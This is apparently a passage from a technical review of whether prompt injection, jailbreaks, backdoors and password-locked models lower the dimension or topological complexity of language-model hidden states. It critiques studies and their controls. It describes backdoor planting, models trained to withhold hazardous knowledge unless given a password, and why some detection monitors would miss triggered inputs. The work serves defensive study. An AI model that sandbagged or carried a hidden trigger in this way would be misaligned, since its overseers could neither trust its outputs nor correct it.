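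- The maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN and Gride all aim at the pointwise dimension.
- Each layer is a Lipschitz map, which means that for some fixed number L, two inputs never end up more than L times as far apart as they started.
- A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension.
- The estimates rise through the early layers.

If the true dimension can only fall or stay level while the estimates rise, the estimates are not tracking it. A constant bias cannot explain the rise, because an estimate that was always, say, half the true dimension could also only fall or stay level.

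Lipschitz maps cannot raise the dimension. A map with Lipschitz constant L sends all points within distance r of a given point to within distance Lr of that point's image, so the ball of radius Lr around the image holds at least as large a share of the cloud as the original ball did. The dimension compares the logarithm of that share with the logarithm of the radius, and the fixed term log L becomes negligible next to log r as r shrinks to zero.

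The Lipschitz premise is least secure for attention. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge that no single L works for standard attention on all possible inputs, though one exists on any bounded set. This exception does little to weaken the argument, because prompts up to a given length start from a finite set of vectors, which is bounded. The argument also holds if the data form several separate pieces with different dimensions, because the proof applies to each piece. When Schulte and Rügamer measured single categories of photographs in an image classifier, the estimates still rose.

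A language model's vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so all possible prompts can be numbered in an infinite list. Each token position in each prompt yields one hidden state, so the hidden states are countable too, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. The intrinsic dimension is therefore zero by the strict definition at every layer, for clean and attacked prompts alike, and no attack can lower it.

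This means the limit in the definition isn't useful to estimate for prompts, but counting neighbours at larger radii still makes sense. Grains of sand on a beach, treated as points, also have dimension zero, yet the number within r metres of a given grain grows as r².

The growth rate at a finite radius can also rise under a Lipschitz map. Suppose 100 points are scattered over a strip of paper one metre long and one millimetre wide. Most neighbours lie several millimetres apart along the strip, so TwoNN gives a value close to 1. Stretching the width a thousandfold, which is a Lipschitz map with L = 1,000, turns the strip into a square, and TwoNN now gives about 2, although the true dimension was 2 before the stretch as well. A layer could raise the estimates in the same way, by magnifying differences that were too small to affect the distances between sampled points. The objection therefore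 shows that the estimates are not pointwise dimensions, but they may still describe something real about the cloud.

### What the estimates respond to

To find out what does drive the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer examined the last-token states of 10,000 prompts in three language models. Distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer, and in the early layers near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios of their distances towards 1. For example, if two neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.2 both move one unit further away, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1. If every ratio in a cloud changed this way, its TwoNN estimate would rise from 5.5 to 10.5.

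Schulte and Rügamer ruled out the number of coordinates as a cause, since it is the same at every layer, and average cosine similarity changed little. The hidden states got longer as the distances grew, but multiplying all the distances by the same factor doesn't change their ratios, so greater length cannot be the whole explanation. The entropy of the covariance spectrum, on which effective rank is based, rose and fell in much the same pattern as the estimates. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mostly reflect how widely variance is spread over straight directions.

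If so, a study that found both a lower effective rank and a lower intrinsic dimension under attack would have found the same thing twice. But the evidence for this is a resemblance between curves across layers, which doesn't show that the two measures would change in the same way under attack, and they clearly differ on the watch spring.

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that the estimate also depends on how many different words the texts end on. They built sets of 10,000 text fragments, varying the number of different final nouns from one to 10,000, and applied Gride to the last-token states. Fragments that end on the same word cluster together. When a word has more fragments than the neighbourhood has members, the estimate reflects the variation within that word's cluster. With fewer fragments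 per word, the neighbourhood extends into other clusters, and the estimate reflects the arrangement of different words and is higher. The switch begins where the neighbourhood size equals the number of fragments per word, which they confirmed in eight models.

The effect can reverse a comparison. Nouns had a much higher estimate than prepositions in ordinary text, where the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions. When the sample had 25 words of each kind and 400 fragments per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

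Attack data could easily contain the same imbalance. Suppose a researcher measures hidden states at the last word of 1,000 clean prompts, which end in many different ways, and of 1,000 jailbreaks built from ten templates with fixed endings. With a neighbourhood size of 64, the 100 prompts from one template can fill a neighbourhood by themselves, while the clean neighbourhoods mix many endings. The jailbreaks could then have a much lower estimated dimension even if every attack failed. Measuring both groups at the same chat-template token removes the difference in final words, but prompts from one jailbreak template may still cluster because of their shared text.

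The Lipschitz argument constrains what happens to one set of inputs between layers, so it does not rule out comparing clean and attacked prompts at a single layer. True dimension is zero for both sets, so the comparison can only show that the number of neighbours changes with distance differently in the two sets at a given scale. Attributing that difference to the attack requires using the same number of prompts, neighbourhood size, endings and text length for both.

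### Evidence from attacks

The best-known early result on attacks and intrinsic dimension is the opposite of collapse. In 2018, Ma and colleagues found that local intrinsic dimension was higher around adversarial images (photographs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong) than around normal ones, and they built a detector that used this difference. Later that year, Athalye and colleagues showed that the detector missed adversarial images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even when the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. A higher local dimension was therefore not a reliable sign of an attack.

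A high estimate of local dimension may also mean only that a point lies away from the rest of the data. Suppose the clean points lie on a flat sheet, and one of them has its two nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 2. Moving that point ten units off the sheet changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20, so their ratio drops from 2 to 1.015. The logarithm of that ratio is about what one would expect in 68 dimensions, although the point moved in only one direction.

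This affects how the image result bears on the collapse hypothesis. Local dimension measured against clean neighbours describes where an attacked input lies relative to normal data, while the dimension of a cloud of attacked inputs describes how those inputs vary among themselves. If many attacked points lay along a line ten units above the sheet, each could have a high local dimension relative to the clean points even though their own cloud had a dimension of 1.

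Work on truthfulness has also found a rise. Osman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Srinivasa and Chang in which activations had a higher local dimension when a model made up an answer than when it answered correctly. These failures involved no attacker, so the result is at most indirect evidence about takeover.

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest differences for jailbreaks. The study used about 1,200 benign and 1,300 adversarial prompts, including role-play jailbreaks and automatically generated strings. The average local dimension was 19.5 for the adversarial prompts and 3.5 for the benign ones, and a detector that combined this measure with a measure of curvature classified 99 percent of prompts correctly. The paper's formula multiplies the usual estimate by the number of neighbours, so the ratio between the groups is more informative than the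 values.

However, Yung and colleagues measured these figures in a small separate network, not in the attacked model. They trained this network to tell four collections of benign prompts apart, and such training tends to pull each collection into a compact cluster. The adversarial prompts belonged to none of the four collections, so they may simply have landed between the clusters, like the point above the sheet.

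Their other measurements did not show this separation. When they represented each word in a prompt as a point, using vectors from the language model RoBERTa, the average local dimension was around 10 for most collections, both benign and adversarial. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. When they computed a single estimate for each prompt, it mainly tracked the prompt's length, with a correlation of 0.92.

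Viswanathan and colleagues ran malicious and benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens through Llama 3 8B, applied Gride to the hidden states of each prompt's tokens at every layer, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting profiles. It labelled 90 to 94 percent of prompts correctly on three datasets, compared with 52 to 80 percent for two widely used safety classifiers. The profiles evidently differ between the groups, but the accuracy figures don't show which group has the higher intrinsic dimension, and the classifier could rely on a rise at some layers and a fall at others. The labels also record whether a prompt was malicious, not whether the model complied.

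The profiles may partly reflect how predictable the text is. Across 2,244 ordinary prompts, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the dimension was higher when the average surprisal was higher, that is, when the model had given the actual next tokens lower probabilities. This held in all four models they tested, from the early layers onwards. Gibberish attack strings are highly surprising, while a fluent role-play prompt may be less surprising than a benign page of code. Two successful attacks could therefore move the dimension in opposite directions.

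A classifier trained on the entropy of the model's intermediate predictions, a more direct measure of the model's uncertainty, did better than the dimension profiles on two of the three datasets. On the third, which consisted of jailbreak attempts and benign prompts, the dimension profiles reached 92 percent and entropy 65. But for shorter prompts from the same dataset, the dimension profiles reached 59 to 68 percent and entropy 88 to 98. A reversal this large suggests the results depend heavily on which prompts fall into each length range.

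Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They corrupted 300 passages in several ways and applied TwoNN to the token states of GPT-2, a small early language model. One corruption was HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose the replacement tokens that most increase its prediction error. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. With up to 30 percent of the tokens replaced, both versions raised the estimated dimension, but HotFlip raised it more, so the choice of tokens had an effect beyond the number and position of the edits.

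HotFlip also raised the average surprisal further, to 11.0 against 8.5 for the random tokens and 3.9 for clean text, which fits the link between dimension and unpredictability. That link has exceptions, since random characters and typing errors also made the text much more surprising but lowered the estimate in the early layers. Chan and colleagues note that such errors change how the text splits into tokens, which makes clean and corrupted passages harder to compare. The experiment used HotFlip only to make GPT-2 predict badly. The model had no safety training to overcome and no user's instruction to abandon, so the results provide little evidence about takeover.

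Backdoors add a complication because they involve training, which can itself lower the dimension of hidden states. *Less is More* (Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt et al., 2025) applied TwoNN within small neighbourhoods of RoBERTa's token states before and after further training on a collection of dialogues. The local dimension fell markedly for dialogues from the same source, including ones held out of training, but hardly changed for Wikipedia articles or Reddit comments. The averages before and after training differed by 1.19 standard deviations for the dialogues and by about 0.1 for the other texts. An attacker who trains a model on inputs containing a trigger might lower the dimension of triggered inputs in the same way. Attributing such a drop to the backdoor would require a second model, trained equally long on the same kind of text with a harmless trigger.

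No estimate of intrinsic dimension appears to have been published for injected prompts, or for jailbreaks sorted by whether they succeeded. The closest measurement is Fay and colleagues' local dispersion ratio, which compares variances within small neighbourhoods instead of estimating a dimension. Existing estimates mostly show higher dimensions for attacked inputs, but they come from image classifiers, a separately trained network and a small model that nobody was trying to take over.

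## Topological compression under prompt injection and in password-locked models

The study closest to the collapse hypothesis, by Fay and colleagues (ICLR 2026), uses persistent homology, a different kind of measurement from those described so far. Persistent homology connects the points of a cloud over longer and longer distances and records how they join up. Fay and colleagues concluded that attacks make the space of hidden states "structurally simpler". Whether this also means lower-dimensional depends on what the method counts.

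### Persistent homology on four points

Take four points at the corners of a rectangle 3 units wide and 4 units tall. Choose a threshold, connect every pair of points that are no further apart than the threshold, and fill in a triangle wherever three points all connect to one another. Then raise the threshold from zero:

- At 0, there are four separate components, one for each point.
- At 3, the two short sides appear. Each joins two points, which leaves two components.
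- At 4, the two long sides appear. One of them joins the last two components, and the other closes a loop around the empty middle of the rectangle.
- At 5, the diagonals appear. Any three corners now form a triangle, so triangles cover the middle and the loop disappears.

The barcode records these events. Each component has a bar from 0 to the threshold at which it merges into another, and each loop has a bar from its birth to its death. The rectangle gives component bars of length 3, 3 and 4, one component bar that never ends, and one loop bar from 4 to 5.

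The procedure uses only the distances between points, so it works equally well in 4,096 dimensions. In a large cloud, the average length of the component bars describes the typical gap between a point, or a small group of points, and its nearest neighbours. Persistent homology can also find hollow cavities and their higher-dimensional counterparts, but Fay and colleagues stopped at loops because the number of pieces to track can grow exponentially with the number of points.

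### The TaskTracker data

The hidden states came from TaskTracker, a dataset Abdelnabi and colleagues built to study task drift. Its test set has 31,134 clean and 31,134 poisoned examples. Each example combines a user's task with a passage of text, and the poisoned passages also contain an injected instruction, such as a coding exercise, a harmful question or a jailbreak prompt. The six models were Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3-medium (14 billion), Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B.

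Abdelnabi and colleagues wrapped each example in a prompt that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. They recorded the last token's state just before the list would have begun, so none of these models was answering the user at that point. With this wrapper, a poisoned example gives the model an extra request to list. In a check on Mistral 7B, a linear classifier detected injections about as well without the wrapper, so the trace of an injection doesn't depend on it. But a two-dimensional plot of the difference vectors looked noisier, so the cloud's shape may well depend on the wrapper.

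The clean and poisoned examples also use different passages. According to the dataset's appendix, the clean test examples come from HotPotQA, a question-answering collection that usually supplies several paragraphs at a time, while most of the poisoned ones use passages from another collection, SQuAD. This suited Abdelnabi and colleagues, who had trained their detector on data in which an injection always made the text longer and wanted a test in which length would not reveal the injection. Fay and colleagues, however, compared the two halves of the test set, so their comparison mixes any effect of the injection with the effect of the passages. The relevant part of SQuAD has only 1,204 passages, so each one recurs roughly 25 times among the poisoned examples.

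At each of five layers, Fay and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 clean states and 64 of 4,096 poisoned states, and computed a barcode for each subsample. They summarized each barcode with 41 statistics. Thirty-five describe the averages, quartiles, extremes and spread of five quantities: the distances at which components merge, and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of the loops. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and the entropy of their lengths, each computed once for components and once for loops. After discarding statistics that largely duplicated others, they trained a logistic regression to tell clean barcodes from poisoned ones and examined which statistics it relied on.

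### Fewer, later and longer-lived loops

The most informative statistic was the average distance at which components merge, which was larger for poisoned clouds in all six models. Poisoned clouds also tended to have fewer loops, and these formed at larger distances and lasted longer. For three of the models, Fay and colleagues list how many more loops the clean clouds had than the poisoned ones:

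| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 119 | 59 |
| 16 | 18 | 155 | 49 |
| 24 | 80 | 154 | 117 |
| 32 | 192 | 166 | −136 |

The lifetimes of clean loops had higher entropy at every layer in the table except the last layer of Phi-3-mini. Fay and colleagues took this to mean that clean loops have more even lifetimes, but entropy also rises with the number of loops, since N loops with equal lifetimes have an entropy of ln N. The entropy gap may therefore largely reflect the difference in loop counts.

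At layer 24 of Mistral, the clean clouds had 154 more loops than the poisoned ones, and their entropy was 0.207 higher. If the loops' lifetimes were equally uneven in both conditions, these differences would imply roughly 820 loops in a clean cloud and 670 in a poisoned one, a drop of about a fifth.

The pattern has several exceptions. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, the poisoned clouds have more loops than the clean ones. In the last layer of Mixtral, the loops in the poisoned clouds have shorter lifetimes. In Llama 3 70B, the loop count rises at some layers and falls at others without a clear trend, so the largest model lacks the consistent drop in loops that best fits the word "simpler". Its barcodes also cover only the first 32 of its 80 layers. Later merging is the only part of the pattern that Fay and colleagues report for every model.

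### Distance and dimension

Later merging means that neighbouring points are further apart, which can happen in any number of dimensions. Doubling the size of the rectangle, for example, doubles every bar in its barcode, so the component bars now have lengths 6, 6 and 8, and the loop runs from 8 to 10 instead of from 4 to 5. The participation ratio stays at about 1.85.

Enlargement may explain much of the change in the real clouds, since Fay and colleagues computed these barcodes from unscaled distances. If a cloud grows without changing shape, the lifetimes of its loops grow in proportion to their birth distances. At layers 16, 24 and 32 of Mistral, the birth distances of loops in the poisoned clouds were greater by 0.24, 0.57 and 14.7 units, and their lifetimes were longer by 0.005, 0.012 and 0.32. The increase in lifetime was about 2 percent of the increase in birth distance at each layer.

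In a separate experiment on Mistral, clean loops had a median birth of 69.4 and a median death of 71.6, about 3 percent later. The comparison is rough because that cloud was much smaller and came from other data, but the longer lifetimes look like roughly what enlargement would produce. The hidden states might be longer vectors in the poisoned examples, or a few very large coordinates might vary more.

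If two clouds have the same overall extent and the same number of points, later merging suggests more dimensions, because points spread over more dimensions have wider gaps between them. A thousand points spaced evenly along a one-metre line are about a millimetre apart, while a thousand points arranged as a 10 by 10 by 10 grid in a one-metre cube are about 11 centimetres apart.

Enlargement can't explain the drop in the number of loops, because a larger copy of a cloud has exactly as many loops as the original. The number of loops also doesn't measure dimension. The four corners of a square form one loop, while the corners and centre of an equilateral triangle form none, because each corner connects to the centre before it connects to another corner. Both clouds spread equally in two directions, so both have a participation ratio of exactly 2. A barcode records only distances, not directions,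 although Fay and colleagues describe the loops under attack as lying in "fewer directions".

The repeated passages might also lower the loop count. A subsample of 4,096 poisoned examples uses each SQuAD passage three or four times on average. If examples that share a passage have similar hidden states, the subsample behaves like a cloud with fewer points, which has fewer chances to form loops. But repetition would put points closer together, so it doesn't explain why poisoned components merge later.

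### Local dispersion around each example

Fay and colleagues also made a measurement that is much closer to counting dimensions. For each difference vector, which records how the model's state changed when it read the passage, they found the 30 nearest neighbours and calculated the eigenvalues of that neighbourhood. The local dispersion ratio is the sum of all the eigenvalues after the first, divided by the first. If the main direction has a variance of 2 and the variances of the others add up to 7, the ratio is 3.5.

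Adding 1 to the ratio gives the stable rank of the neighbourhood, so the ratio is a local spectral measure. In Fay and colleagues' charts, the average ratios lie between about 3 and 4.75, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 4 to 5.75. A fall in the ratio would be a dimensional collapse in a fairly ordinary sense, though in the difference vectors and at the scale of 30 neighbours.

Across the six models, the clean examples generally had the higher ratio in the first eight layers, but the order often reversed around layer 16. This ratio also underlies the earlier finding that refused injections looked collapsed in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, while executed and ignored ones did not. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model devotes extra capacity to working out an injected instruction and stops that process when it refuses.

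That explanation fits executed injections well enough, but it is less clear why a model would work out an instruction that it then ignored. Perhaps the labels are unreliable. To get such labels, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the poisoned examples again without the wrapper, generated one reply to each, and had GPT-4 judge whether the reply carried out the injected task, refused it or didn't mention it. They point out that an injection with no visible effect in that one run might have succeeded in another. The "ignored" group could therefore contain many injections that the model was close to executing. The measured state and the judged reply also came from different prompts.

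The reported gaps between clean and poisoned examples are probably somewhat inflated, because Fay and colleagues tried several neighbourhood sizes and kept 30, which gave the largest absolute difference. Their significance tests correct for the number of layers but not for this search over sizes. Neighbourhoods also overlap, so the ratios of nearby examples are not independent measurements. The search is less likely to have inflated the contrast between executed and refused injections, because it maximised a different comparison.

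As a control, Fay and colleagues also split the clean examples into two random groups, and the difference in the ratio stayed close to zero. The same was true for the poisoned examples, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation for the gap between clean and poisoned. A third comparison showed systematic differences. Fay and colleagues describe it in the text as a split of a mixed pool into two random halves, which should also give a difference near zero, but they label it "Clean vs Poisoned" in the chart, which would make the differences unsurprising. The random splits can't separate the effect of the injection from that of the passages, because both halves of the clean set draw on HotPotQA.

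Anisotropy didn't increase in most of the models either. Fay and colleagues calculated the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between pairs of difference vectors. In the deeper layers, it was typically higher for poisoned examples, so their difference vectors pointed in more varied directions than the clean ones. Llama 3 70B was an exception in its middle layers, where the poisoned vectors were more alike. In this one dataset, the poisoned hidden states had fewer loops and wider gaps between points, while their difference vectors had more local dimensions in the middle layers and weaker anisotropy in the deeper ones.

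### Coordinates compared between layers

Fay and colleagues also examined how single coordinates of the hidden state change as a model processes one example. For two consecutive layers, they plotted each coordinate as a point, with its value at the earlier layer on one axis and its value at the later layer on the other. Most coordinates change little from one layer to the next, so most points lie near the diagonal. The points for coordinates that change a lot lie farther from it and may form loops, and the total lifetime of these loops was used to measure how complex the change is. They did this for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned examples in each of three models.

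In Mistral 7B, clean examples had a more complex pattern than poisoned ones in the early layers but a less complex one in the later layers, and the two diverged clearly from around layer 12. Llama 3 8B showed a similar crossover at about layer 15. In Phi-3-mini, the clean pattern was more complex throughout.

When Fay and colleagues shuffled the order of the coordinates, the difference between clean and poisoned examples disappeared. Shuffling is a good control because it keeps all the values at each layer but breaks the link between a coordinate's values at the earlier and later layers. The difference must therefore depend on that link. The difference also faded when the two layers were ten apart instead of one.

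These clouds always lie in a plane, so they can't show a loss of dimensions in the hidden states. They suggest that in two of the three models, an attacked input produces more complex changes in the later layers, which is hard to describe as compression.

### Password-locked models

To test a second kind of attack, Fay and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to hide knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. They used GPT-4 to write 3,347 questions modelled on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and kept only questions the original models could answer. Each question appeared twice in training, once with the password and a correct answer, and once with a wrong answer and no password. They recorded the last token's hidden states for held-out questions, with and without the password.

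Password-locked models are sabotaged by default, so if compression accompanies the attacker's goal, the point clouds recorded without the password should have fewer loops, and those loops should form at larger distances. The table shows how the password changed the number of loops and the average distance at which they formed.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B: loops | Llama 3 8B: distance | Mistral 7B: loops | Mistral 7B: distance |
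|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −0.01 | +27 | −0.01 |
| 8 | +28 | −0.34 | +14 | −0.19 |
| 16 | +135 | −0.05 | +11 | +0.04 |
| 24 | +62 | −0.12 | 0 | +0.67 |
| 32 | +28 | −0.98 | +9 | +14.6 |

Llama fits the prediction at all five layers. Mistral fits it at the first two, but from layer 16 onwards the loops form later with the password than without it. By the last layer, this reversed difference is about as large as the one prompt injection produced in the same model. Mistral's loop counts still mostly differ in the expected direction, but only slightly. In Mistral, the classifier treated a short merging distance as a sign of the locked state at every measured layer after the first, whereas in the injection data it had treated a long one as a sign of an attack.

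The password experiment is better than the prompt injection experiment in one respect, because it can use the same questions in both conditions, with only the password differing. The Llama result is therefore some of the better evidence that an attacker's influence can go together with a simpler topology. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sabotage from the effects of adding text to the prompt and of training the models to treat prompts with and without the password differently. Testing a model trained to respond to a password in some harmless way would show how much of the difference comes from the sabotage.

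A smaller problem is the number of questions. Fay and colleagues say they used the same procedure as before, which took subsamples of 4,096 states, but at one state per question, 3,347 questions provide too few states per condition. Unless several states came from each question, the subsamples must have been smaller or contained repeated points.

Compression would also be a poor general way to detect triggers, because in Llama the prompts without the password produced the compressed clouds. A monitor that looked for compression would flag ordinary prompts and miss the ones with the trigger.

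### Perfect accuracy and the controls

The logistic regression distinguished clean barcodes from poisoned ones with 100 percent accuracy at every layer tested in all six models. Because each barcode summarises 4,096 examples, a slight but consistent difference between the clean and poisoned pools is enough to produce this result. If one coin lands heads 50 percent of the time and another 55 percent, a single toss is weak evidence of which coin was used, but the share of heads in 4,096 tosses identifies the coin with an error rate of less than one in a thousand.

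The training and test data also overlapped. Each condition had 64 subsamples of 4,096 states from a pool of only 31,134, so each state appears about eight times on average. Fay and colleagues used 70 percent of the subsamples for training, or about 45 per condition. If they drew the subsamples at random from the whole pool, more than 99 percent of the states in a test subsample had already appeared in training. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise new samples from the two pools it was trained on, but not that it would work on new prompts.

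Overlap doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high accuracy, though. When Fay and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral with fewer and smaller subsamples, they still got perfect results at the later layers with only 30 subsamples of 100 states per condition. At that size, fewer than one in ten test states would have appeared in training. The two pools do differ in shape, but two collections of Wikipedia passages might differ in shape without any injection. Comparing clean HotPotQA examples with clean SQuAD examples would show by how much.

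They also compared their classifier with three standard linear methods, which were less accurate at layer 1 of Mistral, scoring 99.5, 88.75 and 87 percent. From layer 8 onwards, the linear methods scored between 99.5 and 100 percent. However, they had to classify single hidden states, which is much harder than classifying a cloud of 4,096. Someone checking whether a particular email contains an injection has only one state to examine. Fay and colleagues present the barcodes as a complement to linear methods and say that their main interest is in interpreting the differences.

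The last control used attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to get injected emails past several defences, including one based on TaskTracker. Fay and colleagues had a language model write 100 clean emails for comparison, checked them by hand, and computed barcodes at layer 16 of Mistral 7B.

| | Clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Components at the start | 64 | 50 |
| Median merging distance | 56.1 | 58.9 |
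| Mean merging distance | 55.4 | 51.7 |
| Loops | 12 | 4 |
| Median distance at which loops form | 69.4 | 84.9 |

The attack cloud again has fewer loops, and they form later. This is useful evidence because the attackers were trying to avoid detection and the texts are unrelated to HotPotQA or SQuAD. But each point starts as its own component, so the attack cloud seems to have had only 50 points to the other cloud's 64, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops. If loops were proportional to points, the attack cloud would have had about nine loops instead of four, so the difference in size probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

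The mean merging distance, the most informative statistic in the main experiment, moved in the opposite direction. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack states very close together and prefer the median, which rose by 5 percent. Because the comparison has only one small cloud on each side, neither that rise nor the loss of eight loops is strong evidence.

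## Neural collapse and backdoors

Training can lower the dimension of a network's hidden states without any attack. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern they called neural collapse. When an image classifier keeps training long after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images, its features, which are the vectors it computes just before its last layer, settle into a simple, symmetric arrangement.

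### Four properties and their metrics

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) gives metrics for all four properties of neural collapse. Every metric would be zero in a perfectly collapsed network. K is the number of classes.

- Vanishing scatter: the features of each class shrink to their mean. The metric compares the scatter within classes with the scatter between the class means.
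- Equal spacing: measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle. One metric is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. Another is the largest gap between any pair's cosine similarity and the ideal value, −1/(K − 1).
- Alignment: the last layer has one weight vector per class, which comes to point in the same direction as the class mean. The metric is the squared difference between the weights and the means after scaling both to the same overall size.
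- Nearest mean: the network picks the class whose mean lies closest to the image's features. The metric is the share of images for which the last layer and this rule disagree.

With three classes, the equally spaced means form an equilateral triangle, which spans two dimensions, and the cosine between any two is −1/2. With four, they form a tetrahedron, which spans three dimensions, and the cosine is −1/3. In general, K equally spaced means span K − 1 dimensions. This is the most that any K centred means can span, because they add up to zero and the last one follows from the others.

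The features of a fully collapsed classifier with ten classes of equal size therefore have a participation ratio of 9, even if each feature vector has 512 numbers. Within any one class, the features have dimension zero. Such collapse is a normal result of successful training, so low dimension alone does not indicate an attack.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proved that if K centred means have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1) however they are arranged, so this common check cannot show whether they are equally spaced. For example, four means at the corners of a square have a cosine of 0 for each of the four neighbouring pairs and −1 for each of the two opposite pairs. The average is −1/3, the same as for the tetrahedron, though the square has only two dimensions. Abrahao withdrew some earlier claims of neural collapse in language models for this reason.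 The angle metric that Gu and colleagues use avoids the problem because it takes the largest gap from −1/(K − 1) instead of averaging the cosines. It would give the square a value of 0.67.

### How far language models collapse

A language model is also a classifier, with every token in its vocabulary as a class. But Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that language modelling breaks all the usual conditions for neural collapse. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but its 4,096-dimensional hidden states have room for at most 4,097 equally spaced class means. Some tokens are far more common than others, and developers usually stop training long before the model predicts its training text perfectly.

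Perfect prediction is impossible because the same words can be followed by different ones. Wu and Papyan trained their models on simple children's stories, more than half of which open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows that phrase in only three quarters of those stories.

They trained hundreds of small models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, and found that some of the properties partly emerged. Larger and longer-trained models had less scatter within classes, and their last layer agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. Their class means also spread more evenly over a sphere, though they could not reach equal spacing. The weights did not align with the means.

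In larger models, most of the variance in hidden states is still among states that precede the same token. Abrahao grouped hidden states from near the end of 14 models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, by the token that came next. In complete collapse, all the states in a group would be identical. Differences within groups made up 79 to 91 percent of the total variance in 13 of the models and 69 percent in the other. This share did not shrink consistently with model size.

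Abrahao explains this by noting that hidden states must retain information from the context. Suppose a category contains the tokens "he" and "she", and the right choice depends on a name earlier in the text. If every hidden state in the category were identical, the last layer would assign the same probabilities whatever the name was. The states must therefore stay apart, and the minimum separation grows with how much the context reveals about the choice. Abrahao proved this lower limit for categories of two tokens and conjectured that it holds for larger ones.

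By the same argument, a backdoor could produce a collapse if it makes a model give one fixed reply to every triggered input. The reply depends only on the trigger, so the lower limit would not stop the triggered states from shrinking towards a point. But if a jailbreak gets a model to answer many different harmful questions, the hidden states have to keep much of their spread, because each answer still depends on the context.

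### Backdoored image classifiers

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to disturb neural collapse, because a trigger sends images from every class to a single target class, which is a very asymmetric thing for a network to learn. To plant each backdoor, they added a trigger to a share of the images in every other class and relabelled them as the target. They then compared the resulting classifiers with clean ones. The effect was clearest on traffic signs:

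| Images poisoned | Scatter within classes | Unevenness of weight lengths | Disagreement with nearest-mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0% |
| 5% | 1.35 | 0.22 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 0.26 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 5.06 | 0.28 | 16.8% |

On this measure, a backdoored classifier looks less collapsed than a clean one. The result is much weaker on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. There the scatter metric was 0.892 in the clean model, 0.917 with 1 percent of the images poisoned and 0.883 with 5 percent. Gu and colleagues write that clean models collapse at least as far on every metric, but the 5 percent model is an exception. The metric for unevenness in the lengths of the weight vectors did rise, from 0.009 to 0.053. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the scatter metric showed no clear difference, though the lengths again became more uneven.

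Poisoning also enlarges the target class. If the 43 classes in the traffic-sign collection were equally large, moving 20 percent of the images from the other 42 into the target class would make it 9.4 times its original size, and almost nine in ten of its images would carry the trigger. Equal class sizes are one of the usual conditions for neural collapse, so the imbalance may cause some of the disturbance. Training a clean classifier with one equally oversized class would show how much. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since poisoning 5 percent of CIFAR-100 makes the target class about six times its original size but barely changes the scatter.

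Gu and colleagues turned their finding into a repair method. They overwrite the weights of the last layer with a randomly oriented set of perfectly symmetric vectors, freeze them, and retrain the rest of the network on a small set of clean images. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, this cut the attack's success rate from 95 to 2.9 percent and raised accuracy on clean images from 89 to 92 percent. Retraining on the same images without replacing the last layer reduced the success rate to 10 percent. Against a more sophisticated attack on a vision transformer, ordinary retraining left the success rate at 100 percent, while the repair reduced it to 11 percent.

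The backdoor can work without the asymmetry. Gu and colleagues also trained a classifier whose last layer was fixed in the symmetric arrangement from the start, and the backdoor still worked 91 percent of the time. They see the drop of about four points as evidence that backdoors and neural collapse are incompatible, but such a small drop is weak evidence for that. Replacing the layer with a new random symmetric one and retraining then cut the rate to 2.6 percent. The repair may therefore work because it replaces the weights the backdoor relied on, whether or not the new ones are symmetric. Repeating it with random asymmetric weights would test this.

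### Triggered inputs in models that reason in hidden states

In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Parekh studied language models that reason by feeding a hidden state back in as the next input several times before answering, instead of writing their steps down as text. Parekh gave these models triggered inputs, grouped the hidden states by answer, and divided the scatter within the groups by the scatter between their means.

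For the first reasoning step on true-or-false logic questions, this ratio was 647,367 in a clean model and 56 in a backdoored one. It fell from 41,782 to 2.3 on another logic task, and from 43,052 to 3.1 for a larger model on math problems. Parekh concludes that neural collapse pulls the triggered states onto a tight point associated with the wrong answer.

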